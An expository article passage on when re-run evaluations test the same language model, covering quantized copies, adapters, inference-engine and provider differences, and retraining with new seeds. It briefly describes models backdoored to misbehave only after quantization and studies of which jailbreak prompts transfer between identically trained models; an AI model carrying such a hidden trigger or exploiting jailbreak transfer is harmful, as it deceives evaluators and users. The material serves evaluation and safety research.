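Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantizing to 4 bits rounds the weights heavily, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over four, and may then fit on a laptop.

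Quantized copies are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants there, 13 of them quantized copies. If B downloads one of these copies, its weights differ from the original's, so by the strict rule B has a different model.

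Differences in numerical precision hardly affect average scores. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five models at several precisions on four benchmarks and found no drop larger than 3.1 points, but it warns against concluding from this that quantization is safe.

A quantized copy can score about the same as the original while getting different questions right, because gains and losses can cancel out. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of questions that one of the two gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the original gets 143 of 198 questions right, and the quantized copy loses 15 of those but gains 14 others. The score falls only from 72.2% to 71.7%, but the flip rate is 29 out of 198, or 14.6%. Rababah and colleagues derive limits on how much two versions with the same score can differ. If both score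 72%, they must both be right on at least 44% of the questions, but one can be right and the other wrong on as many as 56%.

A flip rate means little without a baseline, though, because sampling also produces flips. A model that has an even chance on 24% of the questions will disagree with itself on about 12% of all questions between runs. The copy's 14.6% would then be barely above the original's own rate. The two kinds of flip may also involve the same questions. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found that quantization does the most damage where the full model was already unsure.

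Deterministic scoring removes this problem, and Rababah and colleagues used it to test four models quantized to between 8 and 2 bits. They conclude that no quantized model acts identically to its parent, but their figures are hard to interpret. On ARC, a science test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, the mildest quantization, and then stayed within a point of that down to 3 bits. Vicuna-7B's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. This suggests that the original models ran under a different set-up from the quantized ones. They also treat 68.2% agreement as a flip rate of 31.8%, but they count agreement only on questions that both versions got right, so the remaining 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong. Their accuracy figures put the flip rate closer to 15%.

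Comparisons among the quantized copies are safer, since they were presumably tested with the same set-up. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 62% on ARC at every setting from 8 bits to 4, but 60.4% at 3 bits and 54.2% at 2.

Refusals of harmful requests are less predictable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares the effect of 4-bit rounding with that of other, equally large changes to the weights. The size and direction of the change in refusals varied between models and with the quantization software. Refusals changed in one program's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B but not in another program's copy with the same number of bits per weight. The paper concludes that one has to compare every quantized copy with its original. So "the 4-bit version" is not enough to identify what someone tested, and a rule that allows weight changes up to a certain size would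 treat copies that refuse differently as the same model.

In the worst case, someone introduces the difference deliberately. The same paper cites 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues on models built to be harmless at full precision and to misbehave once a user quantizes them.

### Adapters and light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights untouched. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer trains a small add-on called an adapter. The network then computes Wx + U(Vx) instead of Wx, where x is the input, W is an original weight matrix, and U and V are the adapter's two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, U and V together contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W.

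The developer can distribute the adapter as a separate file or merge it by adding the product UV to W. Since (W + UV)x = Wx + U(Vx), both versions compute the same function, apart from rounding. Merging changes the main file so that it no longer matches the publisher's hash, while a separate adapter leaves the main file matching even if the adapter changes every answer. B therefore has to check both the main file and which adapters are attached.

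Sun and colleagues count an adapter as part of the model, because it consists of trained weights and has no use by itself. That seems right for evaluations, since developers often train adapters to change a model's answers. Some developers also merge several complete models into one, which leaves no single original whose score could carry over to the merged model.

How much a light fine-tune changes behaviour probably depends on what it teaches. An adapter trained on recipes may well leave a science score unchanged, but a small number of added weights doesn't guarantee this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) advises developers to re-test safety after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, though as a precaution rather than in response to a measured effect. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation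 Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) leaves more room for judgement on compressed copies, which regulators "may" assess as modified derivatives, depending on the copies' role and intended use.

### The best case for the weights view

The weights are the one part of an evaluated model that nobody can recreate from a description. A publisher can print the system prompt and temperature for anyone re-running the evaluation to type in, but eight billion weights are too many to enter by hand. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it exactly and verify the copy with a hash, whereas a matching model name doesn't show that the weights are the same.

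The rule of equal weights also leaves no borderline cases. It is too strict about reordered neurons, and perhaps about some quantized copies, but that mistake only leads to an unnecessary re-test. A more tolerant rule is riskier because people might rely on a safety result for a model that behaves differently from the one tested.

These are strong reasons to publish a hash of the weights with every score. But the publisher tested more than the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 pass the same weights check but score five points apart. A publisher can cover much of the rest by signing more files. The bundle that Maruseac and colleagues describe can already include the tokenizer and configuration, and the publisher could add the chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and any adapters.

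D, who has no files, would need another way to check what the provider is running, such as secure hardware that can verify the software on it. B can check the whole bundle, and if everything matches, the remaining differences are in the inference engine and the hardware.

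## What changes when the same weights run elsewhere

Suppose B has checked that every file in the bundle matches the publisher's. B then loads the files into a different inference engine, on a different kind of GPU (the graphics processor that runs most language models), and sets the temperature to zero so that no sampling is involved. Many of B's answers will probably still not match the publisher's word for word, and the score may differ too.

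### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The 16-bit format bfloat16, in which many language models run, keeps eight significant binary digits. The next number above 1 that it can store is 1.0078125, so it rounds a value between the two down to 1 if it is below about 1.0039 and up to 1.0078125 if it is above.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. If the computer starts with the 1, then 1 + 0.0016 rounds back to 1, and so does 1 + 0.0027, so the total is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the exact total, 1.0043, rounds up to 1.0078125. In the ordinary 32-bit format, which keeps 24 binary digits, both orders give the same total.

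A language model computes sums with thousands of terms for every token. The GPU splits this work among many small processors called cores, and the order of addition depends on the split.

### How other people's requests change an answer

Inference engines save time by processing several requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the engine splits each sum between several cores and then adds their subtotals. In the example, one core working from left to right gets 1. If a second core takes the last two numbers, the subtotals are 1 and 0.0043, and the total is 1.0078125.

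Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, names changing batch sizes as the main reason model services give varying answers at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that cores running in parallel may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding is the underlying cause, but says the calculations used to generate text don't normally depend on which core finishes first. When it multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but each user controls only their own requests and can't see how many others the server is handling.

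B has more control over batch size than D. If B is the only user of the machine and always sends one question at a time, the batch size never changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats batch size as the factor that makes answers vary on a single GPU. B's answers can still differ from the publisher's if the publisher sent 32 questions at once.

These rounding differences are tiny and change the text only where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model in one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, the same model at the same point in the same answer gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", so each run generated the rest of its answer from different text.

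Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a harness checking his birthplace could mark both as correct. Counting different answers can therefore exaggerate how much a score will change.

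### Fixing the order, or making it matter less

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that the engine adds in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 to spread it over four cores, then use a different number of parts when the load changes. The rewritten kernel always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the subtotals stay the same. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

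The fixed order slows the engine because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown may well be smaller in later versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the inference engine SGLang that builds on this work.

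Batch-invariant kernels make results repeatable within one set-up, but B also needs results that match the publisher's. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or software version may give different values, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) confirms that the kernels' results still depend on the chip's architecture. B and the publisher could therefore each get repeatable answers that differ from the other's.

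The other remedy is to keep more digits, so that order matters less. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The least steady was a seven-billion-weight reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger R1. The standard deviation of its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

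The nine points are partly due to how short the test is, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On 500 other mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point between set-ups. Evidently, most of these divergences either left the result unchanged or cancelled out. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME, presumably because a shorter answer has fewer chances for a near-tie.

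Running everything in 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and at most 3.4% of answers diverged. It is a good option for B, but it only reduces differences caused by rounding, and inference engines differ in other ways.

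### The same weights in six programs

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five widely used inference engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming. They set the temperature to zero and the batch size to one, and ran every model in 16-bit precision on a single H100 GPU. They formatted the prompts themselves so that the engines would not apply their own chat templates, and averaged every score over twelve random seeds.

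The table gives the results for three of the models on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Program | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% | 90.83% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% | 90.47% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% | 90.45% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% | 90.45% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% | 90.45% |
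| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% | 90.75% |

The DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on the reference, but its scores on three of the other engines were within a quarter of a point of the reference. Rounding is unlikely to produce this pattern. Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to two default settings.

The first concerns a beginning-of-text marker, which Ollama added to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted, even with the option for unmodified prompts switched on. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the marker raised that model's score by 7.35 points on Ollama and by 4.70 on LMDeploy, which brought LMDeploy level with the other engines. The Qwen3 model was unaffected because its template doesn't use this marker.

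The second is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Ollama applies a penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it. Switching it off by setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. A model has to repeat the same numbers as it works through a calculation, so the penalty could plausibly lower its score. The gains from the two corrections add up to more than the original gap, so their effects must overlap.

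B can correct both settings once B knows about them. Smaller differences then remain because of how each engine does its arithmetic. Several engines save time by storing and reusing their calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which changes how they group the sums. When two tokens tie exactly, PyTorch, the software underneath the reference implementation, takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy takes whichever its parallel search returns. Changing one of these features at a time moved scores on GPQA-Diamond by up to 3.54 points, or seven of its 198 questions. No feature consistently raised or lowered scores.

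Safety results also varied between engines, with the DeepSeek model's failure rate differing by 8.9 points on a set of prompts designed to make models break their rules. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on the mathematics and science tests, so it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the default settings. Whatever the cause, someone who tests a model's refusals in one engine and deploys it in another should repeat the test there.

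The models' ranking changed much less than their scores did. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as on the reference. The exception was GPQA-Diamond on LMDeploy, where two models with close scores swapped places. Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% on the reference and 35.35% on LMDeploy, while the DeepSeek model scored 33.33% and 35.86%. A claim that one model is clearly better than another will therefore usually hold on a different engine, but the publisher's claim that this model scores 72% may not.

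It is more natural to say that Ollama ran the same model with unsuitable settings than that it ran a different model. The weights were the same, and without the marker and the penalty the score would presumably have been close to the others. But B can recognise this only by knowing how the publisher ran the model, and publications often omit that. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent conference papers that ran open models without releasing any code, and only 36% of them named the inference engine.

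### When B rents the machine

The largest open models need several expensive GPUs, so B may have to pay a provider to run the published weights. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each. It found differences between providers for every model, and considers the provider the biggest source of variation in evaluations of open models.

Many of the failures had little to do with the model's ability. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers or cut them off early, and a few enforced a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA answers, so Epoch AI had to drop the providers whose limits were too low. When requests went to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers,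 the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason didn't reach the model, so it performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high".

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. That is reasonable for comparing providers, but it makes the models look worse than they are. In its own published evaluations, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. B should do the same, or at least report failed requests separately from wrong answers. Sarkar's 60-second time limit shows that a connection problem can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

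Providers also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says new models often come with serving bugs that providers fix later. People most want independent results in the first weeks after a release, when these bugs may still be present. If B gets a low score in the first week, it is worth re-running the test a month later before disputing the publisher's claim.

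Even the interface can affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate. But small differences may be noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, and its scores varied about as much when Epoch AI changed nothing. A gap of a few points between two providers after only four runs is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

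### Sending the same request again

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested how consistently a hosted model repeats its answers. They wanted to use a language model to judge arithmetic solutions, so they sent it 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten candidate solutions. At least 24 hours later, they sent byte-identical requests again. They had decided in advance that the complete ranking had to match in 99% of cases, but it matched in 78%. All the replies were valid, and the metadata returned with them had not changed.

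To test whether the provider had changed something overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests another ten times, five times on each of two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the overnight wait probably did not cause the disagreement. A second round over five days gave almost the same result. At four providers, the median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

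OpenAI was one of the four, and its system_fingerprint strings again changed often. Its rankings agreed 85.4% of the time when the strings matched and 88.4% when they differed, so a matching string didn't make agreement more likely. DeepSeek's string never changed during the test, yet its rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time.

A ranking task magnifies small changes, so these rates are less alarming for anyone in D's position than they sound. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the whole ranking counts as different if the judge swaps a single pair of neighbours. In the original replay, 98.6% of the pairs kept their order, 95% of the rankings kept the same winner, and 78% of the complete rankings matched. If each pair had varied independently, only a little over half of the complete rankings would have matched, but the swaps were concentrated in 22 of the rankings.

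Near-ties make it worse. In an earlier experiment, Zhu and Zhang had a model estimate the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When they repeated a question, the estimate typically moved by less than 0.01. But in about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong. In those tasks, the two closest estimates typically differed by less than a billionth, so their order was practically random. The 78% therefore doesn't imply that 22% of D's quiz answers would switch between right and wrong. The 95% agreement on the winner is probably a closer guide for a multiple-choice test, though still a rough one.

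Zhu and Zhang also tried B's approach, running an open model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. While the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the complete rankings matched. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, about the level of the hosted services. Both figures exclude malformed rankings, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%.

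This is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical answers, since batch-invariant kernels should keep the load from affecting the answers. Zhu and Zhang tested only one model on one set-up and did not record the driver version, so the fault may lie in that set-up rather than in the method. But B can't assume that switching on a deterministic mode makes the answers repeatable, and has to check this with as much traffic as the real test will produce.

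### A ladder of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report how firmly it pins down the model, on a scale with three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can specify | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only a model name | A claim about what the service did during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot identifier that the provider keeps fixed | The weights stay fixed, but answers may still vary |
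| L2 | The evaluator's own copy of the weights with a recorded hash, batch-invariant kernels, and a stated type of hardware and software version | Much steadier answers on a quiet server, though exact repetition still needs checking |

With the ladder, a publisher could tell D a good deal in one line. If the publisher reported L0, D would know not to expect the same model six months later. The ladder also corrects the common belief that a dated snapshot name guarantees identical answers.

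However, the ladder combines the question of which weights B has with the question of whether B's kernels are batch-invariant. A matching hash establishes the weights whatever kernels B uses. If B runs verified weights in an ordinary engine, B knows more about the model's identity than L1 provides but doesn't qualify for L2, so the ladder has no level for this very common case.

L2 also doesn't ensure that two parties agree. The publisher could use one engine and B another, each with a recorded hash, fixed software and perfectly repeatable answers. If one engine inserts an extra marker or penalises repetition, the two parties' scores could still be far apart, as Pape and colleagues' were. To compare results, B needs to match the publisher's engine and settings, or show that the differences don't matter.

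### Which differences averaging removes

Repeating a test removes a difference only if the difference varies from run to run without favouring higher or lower scores. Changes in batch size on a busy server are mostly of this kind. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining the rankings from several calls into one. Two combined rankings agreed completely 98% of the time when each used five calls, and 99.9% of the time when each used nine.

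Ollama's repetition penalty applies to every answer, so more runs would only give B a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Pape and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.7, and the gaps between engines stayed almost the same. A low limit on answer length or a lost reasoning setting also shifts the score in every run.

In most of Pape and colleagues' tests, all twelve runs in the same engine gave exactly the same score. This is expected at temperature zero with one question at a time, since the engine rounds the same way every time. B could repeat the test a hundred times, see no variation, and still get a score several points away from that of a publisher whose engine rounds differently.

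Using more questions helps, because rounding should not favour right answers over wrong ones. Raising the temperature above zero and averaging several runs also helps. In the "know" and "have" example, the probability of "know" fell from 49.75% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, this changed the choice from always "know" to always "have", but at a temperature of one, the model would choose "know" only about three fewer times in every hundred.

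Yuan and colleagues' measurements support this. They ran their least steady model on AIME in six set-ups at a temperature of 0.7. In bfloat16, its average scores over 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the set-ups. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points, no larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, so the remaining variation probably came from random sampling.

Suppose B scores 67% on the publisher's 198 questions, five points below the published result. If both parties average ten sampled runs, chance explains only about a point or two of any remaining gap, under the earlier assumption about how the model's certainty varies between questions. If the gap is still five points, B should compare the exact tokens that reached the network in each party's runs, then the engine's default settings, the length limit and any failed requests. B has good reason to doubt the publisher's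 score only if all of these match.

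## Whether a training recipe yields the same model twice

C trains the model again from scratch, following the publisher's account of the training because there is no weights file to load. This is by far the most expensive way to re-run an evaluation, and it is often impossible because many developers who release weights withhold some or all of the training data. But where the full account exists, C can find out, as B cannot, whether the 72% is peculiar to one set of weights or typical of models trained this way.

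### What a recipe has to fix

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published an unusually complete training recipe. They trained language models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and released the code, the settings and 154 checkpoints of each model. They also released a script that rebuilds the exact sequence of training batches, so researchers can look up which text a model was trained on at each step.

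The order of the data partly determines which data the model sees. The Pile contains about 334 billion tokens and training stopped after 300 billion, so a different shuffle may leave out different documents. The software also joins the shuffled documents and cuts them into pieces of equal length. A new order therefore produces new pieces, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias*.

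The network starts from random weights, which a recipe usually specifies by a seed. The seed isn't enough if C has different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. Ordinary data-loading software also changes the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. The recipe must also fix the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights), its settings, the number format, the hardware and software versions, and the step at which training stops.

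All of this covers only pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and this post-training has its own data, data order and seeds. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to reproduce because the model learns from answers it sampled itself, so an early difference changes the later training data. Developers often sample those answers with one program and update the weights with another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities the two programs compute, which can affect what the model learns.

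C gains little by fixing only some of these ingredients. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss, a measure of prediction error, varied among models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either source alone apparently produces most of the spread, although five runs per condition give only rough estimates. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) supports this with models of 1.3 billion weights, whose benchmark scores varied substantially even when the data order stayed fixed.

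### Changing only the seed

Google released BERT in 2018, and it was the standard language model in research for some years. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained it 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They distinguish an *artifact*, one trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it, and note that most published results about BERT rest on very few artifacts.

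In one test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about occupations. Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. From the same test, Sellam and colleagues calculated a gender-bias score, the correlation between the model's leanings and the real share of women and men in each occupation. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of this range came from a small classifier trained on top of BERT, so they trained 25 classifiers for each of five runs. They compared two of the five, whose average scores were 0.37 and 0.57, a difference that chance does not readily explain (p = 0.009). Two researchers who each tested a different run could therefore have reported weak and strong bias, each correctly for their own copy.

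Van der Wal and colleagues did the same for Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was stable across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs, where the loss spiked during training and accuracy ended more than two standard deviations below the average. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, so at that size C would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a bad run. A developer who sees such a spike may well restart the training from an earlier checkpoint, and the recipe would have to record that too.

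The runs agreed much less on individual questions than on the overall score. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5. If the runs choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Models that score 72% would probably agree more often, because both would be right more often.

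The gender-bias scores of these models also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues blame the tests, which have few or badly written items, and doubt that the models really differed much in bias. They may be right about those tests, but the comparison with 25 classifiers per run makes it harder to explain the differences between BERT runs the same way.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five of the ten Pythia runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they learned which words are common. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they started to use context. The larger models then slowly became more alike again,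 while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Each model's predictions improved throughout, so two runs can both improve while becoming less alike.

At the end of training, the runs agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. This could be a problem for a science quiz, where the right answer often depends on a rare noun, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not test science questions.

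Dahiya and Blondin (October 2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested models on sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", and picking between the two names at random would be right half the time. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they prefer the wrong name, so their accuracy falls below half. Dahiya and Blondin looked for this dip in nine of van der Wal and colleagues' runs with 160 million weights and found it in all of them.

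| What differed between the runs | Lowest accuracy in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 14.7%, 25.3%, 30.7% |
| Data order only | 19.3%, 30.7%, 36.3% |
| Initial weights only | 27.3%, 29.0%, 35.7% |

The claim that this recipe produces a dip is well supported, but one run would not have been enough to predict how deep the next dip would be. It is less clear whether the timing differs between runs. The official model was at its worst at step 2,000 and a separately trained model at step 2,850, but the official checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, so the official model's true low point may also have been close to step 2,850.

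### Which jailbreaks work

The most detailed evidence about safety comes from tests of jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a way that gets the model to answer it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) started from 25 collections of pretraining data. For each collection, the researchers took three one-billion-weight models that differed only in the pretraining seed. They ran the same safety training on each model in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt.

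When two models came from the same pretraining run, the correlation between their results was 0.984 on average. It fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. So a second run of the same recipe resembled the first only slightly more than a run on different data did. When Chang and colleagues looked for the best of 91 attack templates, the same template was best for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

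If C wants to know *how often* the publisher's model fails to refuse, the recipe is more informative. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, though these shares have wide margins of error. Strong attacks also carried over fairly well. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run of the same recipe failed to refuse only about 7% less often. A tester could therefore warn C that such attacks will probably work, but could not say which one will work best.

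In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the order of the safety training made little difference to which prompts worked. Other studies found larger effects from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained an adapter with different seeds and found that scores moved about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three models fine-tuned on identical instructions had similar scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but differed more in cognitive biases, some of which were almost absent with one seed and strong with another. These studies varied different things and measured different behaviour, so C can't assume that changes in post-training have little effect.

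### Rebuilding a released model

Sellam and colleagues hoped to match the original BERT but could not do so on every test with a single set of settings. Models trained for the million steps in the published recipe matched the original on SQuAD, a reading test, but fell short on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE but beat it by 1.9 to 2.9 points on the second version of SQuAD. The original training data was no longer available, so Sellam and colleagues used a newer collection made in the same way. They also changed the length of the pieces of text. The mismatch may come from these differences, chance in the original run, or both.

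*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a very small model (42 million weights) that its developers retrained three times with new seeds on another type of GPU. The original scored 0.700 on one test, and all three new models scored 0.800. Three identical scores suggest that the test has few questions, so the gap may mean little. Still, someone who had only the original score would have underestimated what the recipe usually produces.

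Retraining from a published seed does not necessarily reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues retrained one of their models twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order, but on their own hardware and software. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained from a different seed were. Rounding differences of the kind that change single words in B's answers evidently add up over a training run.

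### Training that repeats exactly

A developer can remove these differences by making every calculation repeatable. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train this way because it lets them replay a failed run to look for the cause. The deterministic mode of one widely used component reduces training throughput by up to 37.9%. DASH reorders the work so that the slowest part of this component runs up to 1.28 times as fast.

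This mode guarantees equal results only on the same machine with the same software, so it doesn't help C, who has different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues call the stronger property reproducibility, meaning that different types of hardware give the same result to the last bit. They wrote a software library that provides this property and used the library to pretrain Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. The library adds numbers in the same order on all hardware, which makes it somewhat slower. It computes each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the type of chip. Where chips differ, it matches the least capable one. For instance, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the library makes all the others do the same.

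Few people could afford to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one. If enough people check different steps, they can together confirm that the stated data and code produced the final weights. This would also rule out training on undisclosed data, which B can't do because a hash of the weights file doesn't reveal what the developer trained on.

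For a model like this, the recipe determines the weights. If C follows it exactly, C gets the publisher's file and is in B's position. But Open-1B is a base model, and the published audit covers only pretraining. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem" for large models, and points to a project that has extended it to reinforcement learning. That project builds on batch-invariant kernels, which slow text generation by about a third.

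An exact repeat also can't tell C what other runs would have produced. For that, C has to change the seed on purpose.

### What C's score can support

The case against treating the recipe as the model has two premises:

1. Unless training repeats bit for bit, a recipe can lead to many different models, depending on chance.
2. These models differ in properties that evaluations measure.

The same training recipe can produce different models, so a result for one applies to the others only to within the variation between them. "Trained by the same recipe" is an equivalence relation, but it is too coarse to identify the evaluated model, because two models that refuse different prompts would count as the same.

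The family is the right subject for other claims. *ReScraper* (2026), which introduces a way of cleaning web text for training, trained five small models on text cleaned this way and five on a rival collection. The worst model trained on the cleaned text beat the best of the others, which is good evidence about the two collections, at least at that size. A single pair of runs can mislead. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training on artificial data first. On a grammar test, the effect ranged across three seeds from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

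More seeds don't make up for too few test items. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing BERT's gender bias, using 25 runs of each and a test with 60 occupations. One method looked clearly better when they allowed only for chance in the seeds (p = 0.005). The difference was no longer convincing when they also allowed for chance in the choice of occupations, by repeatedly resampling both seeds and occupations (p = 0.13).

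C can use the spread to judge the publisher's 72%. Suppose C trains k models and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Another model from the same recipe should then score within t × s × √(1 + 1/k) of C's average 95% of the time, where t comes from Student's t-distribution. This margin is about 5s for three models, 2.4s for ten and 2.1s for 25. If C's three models average 68% with a standard deviation of one point, the expected range is about 63% to 73%, which includes the publisher's 72%. The calculation also assumes that the publisher didn't train several models and release the best one, which would make its score higher than C should expect.

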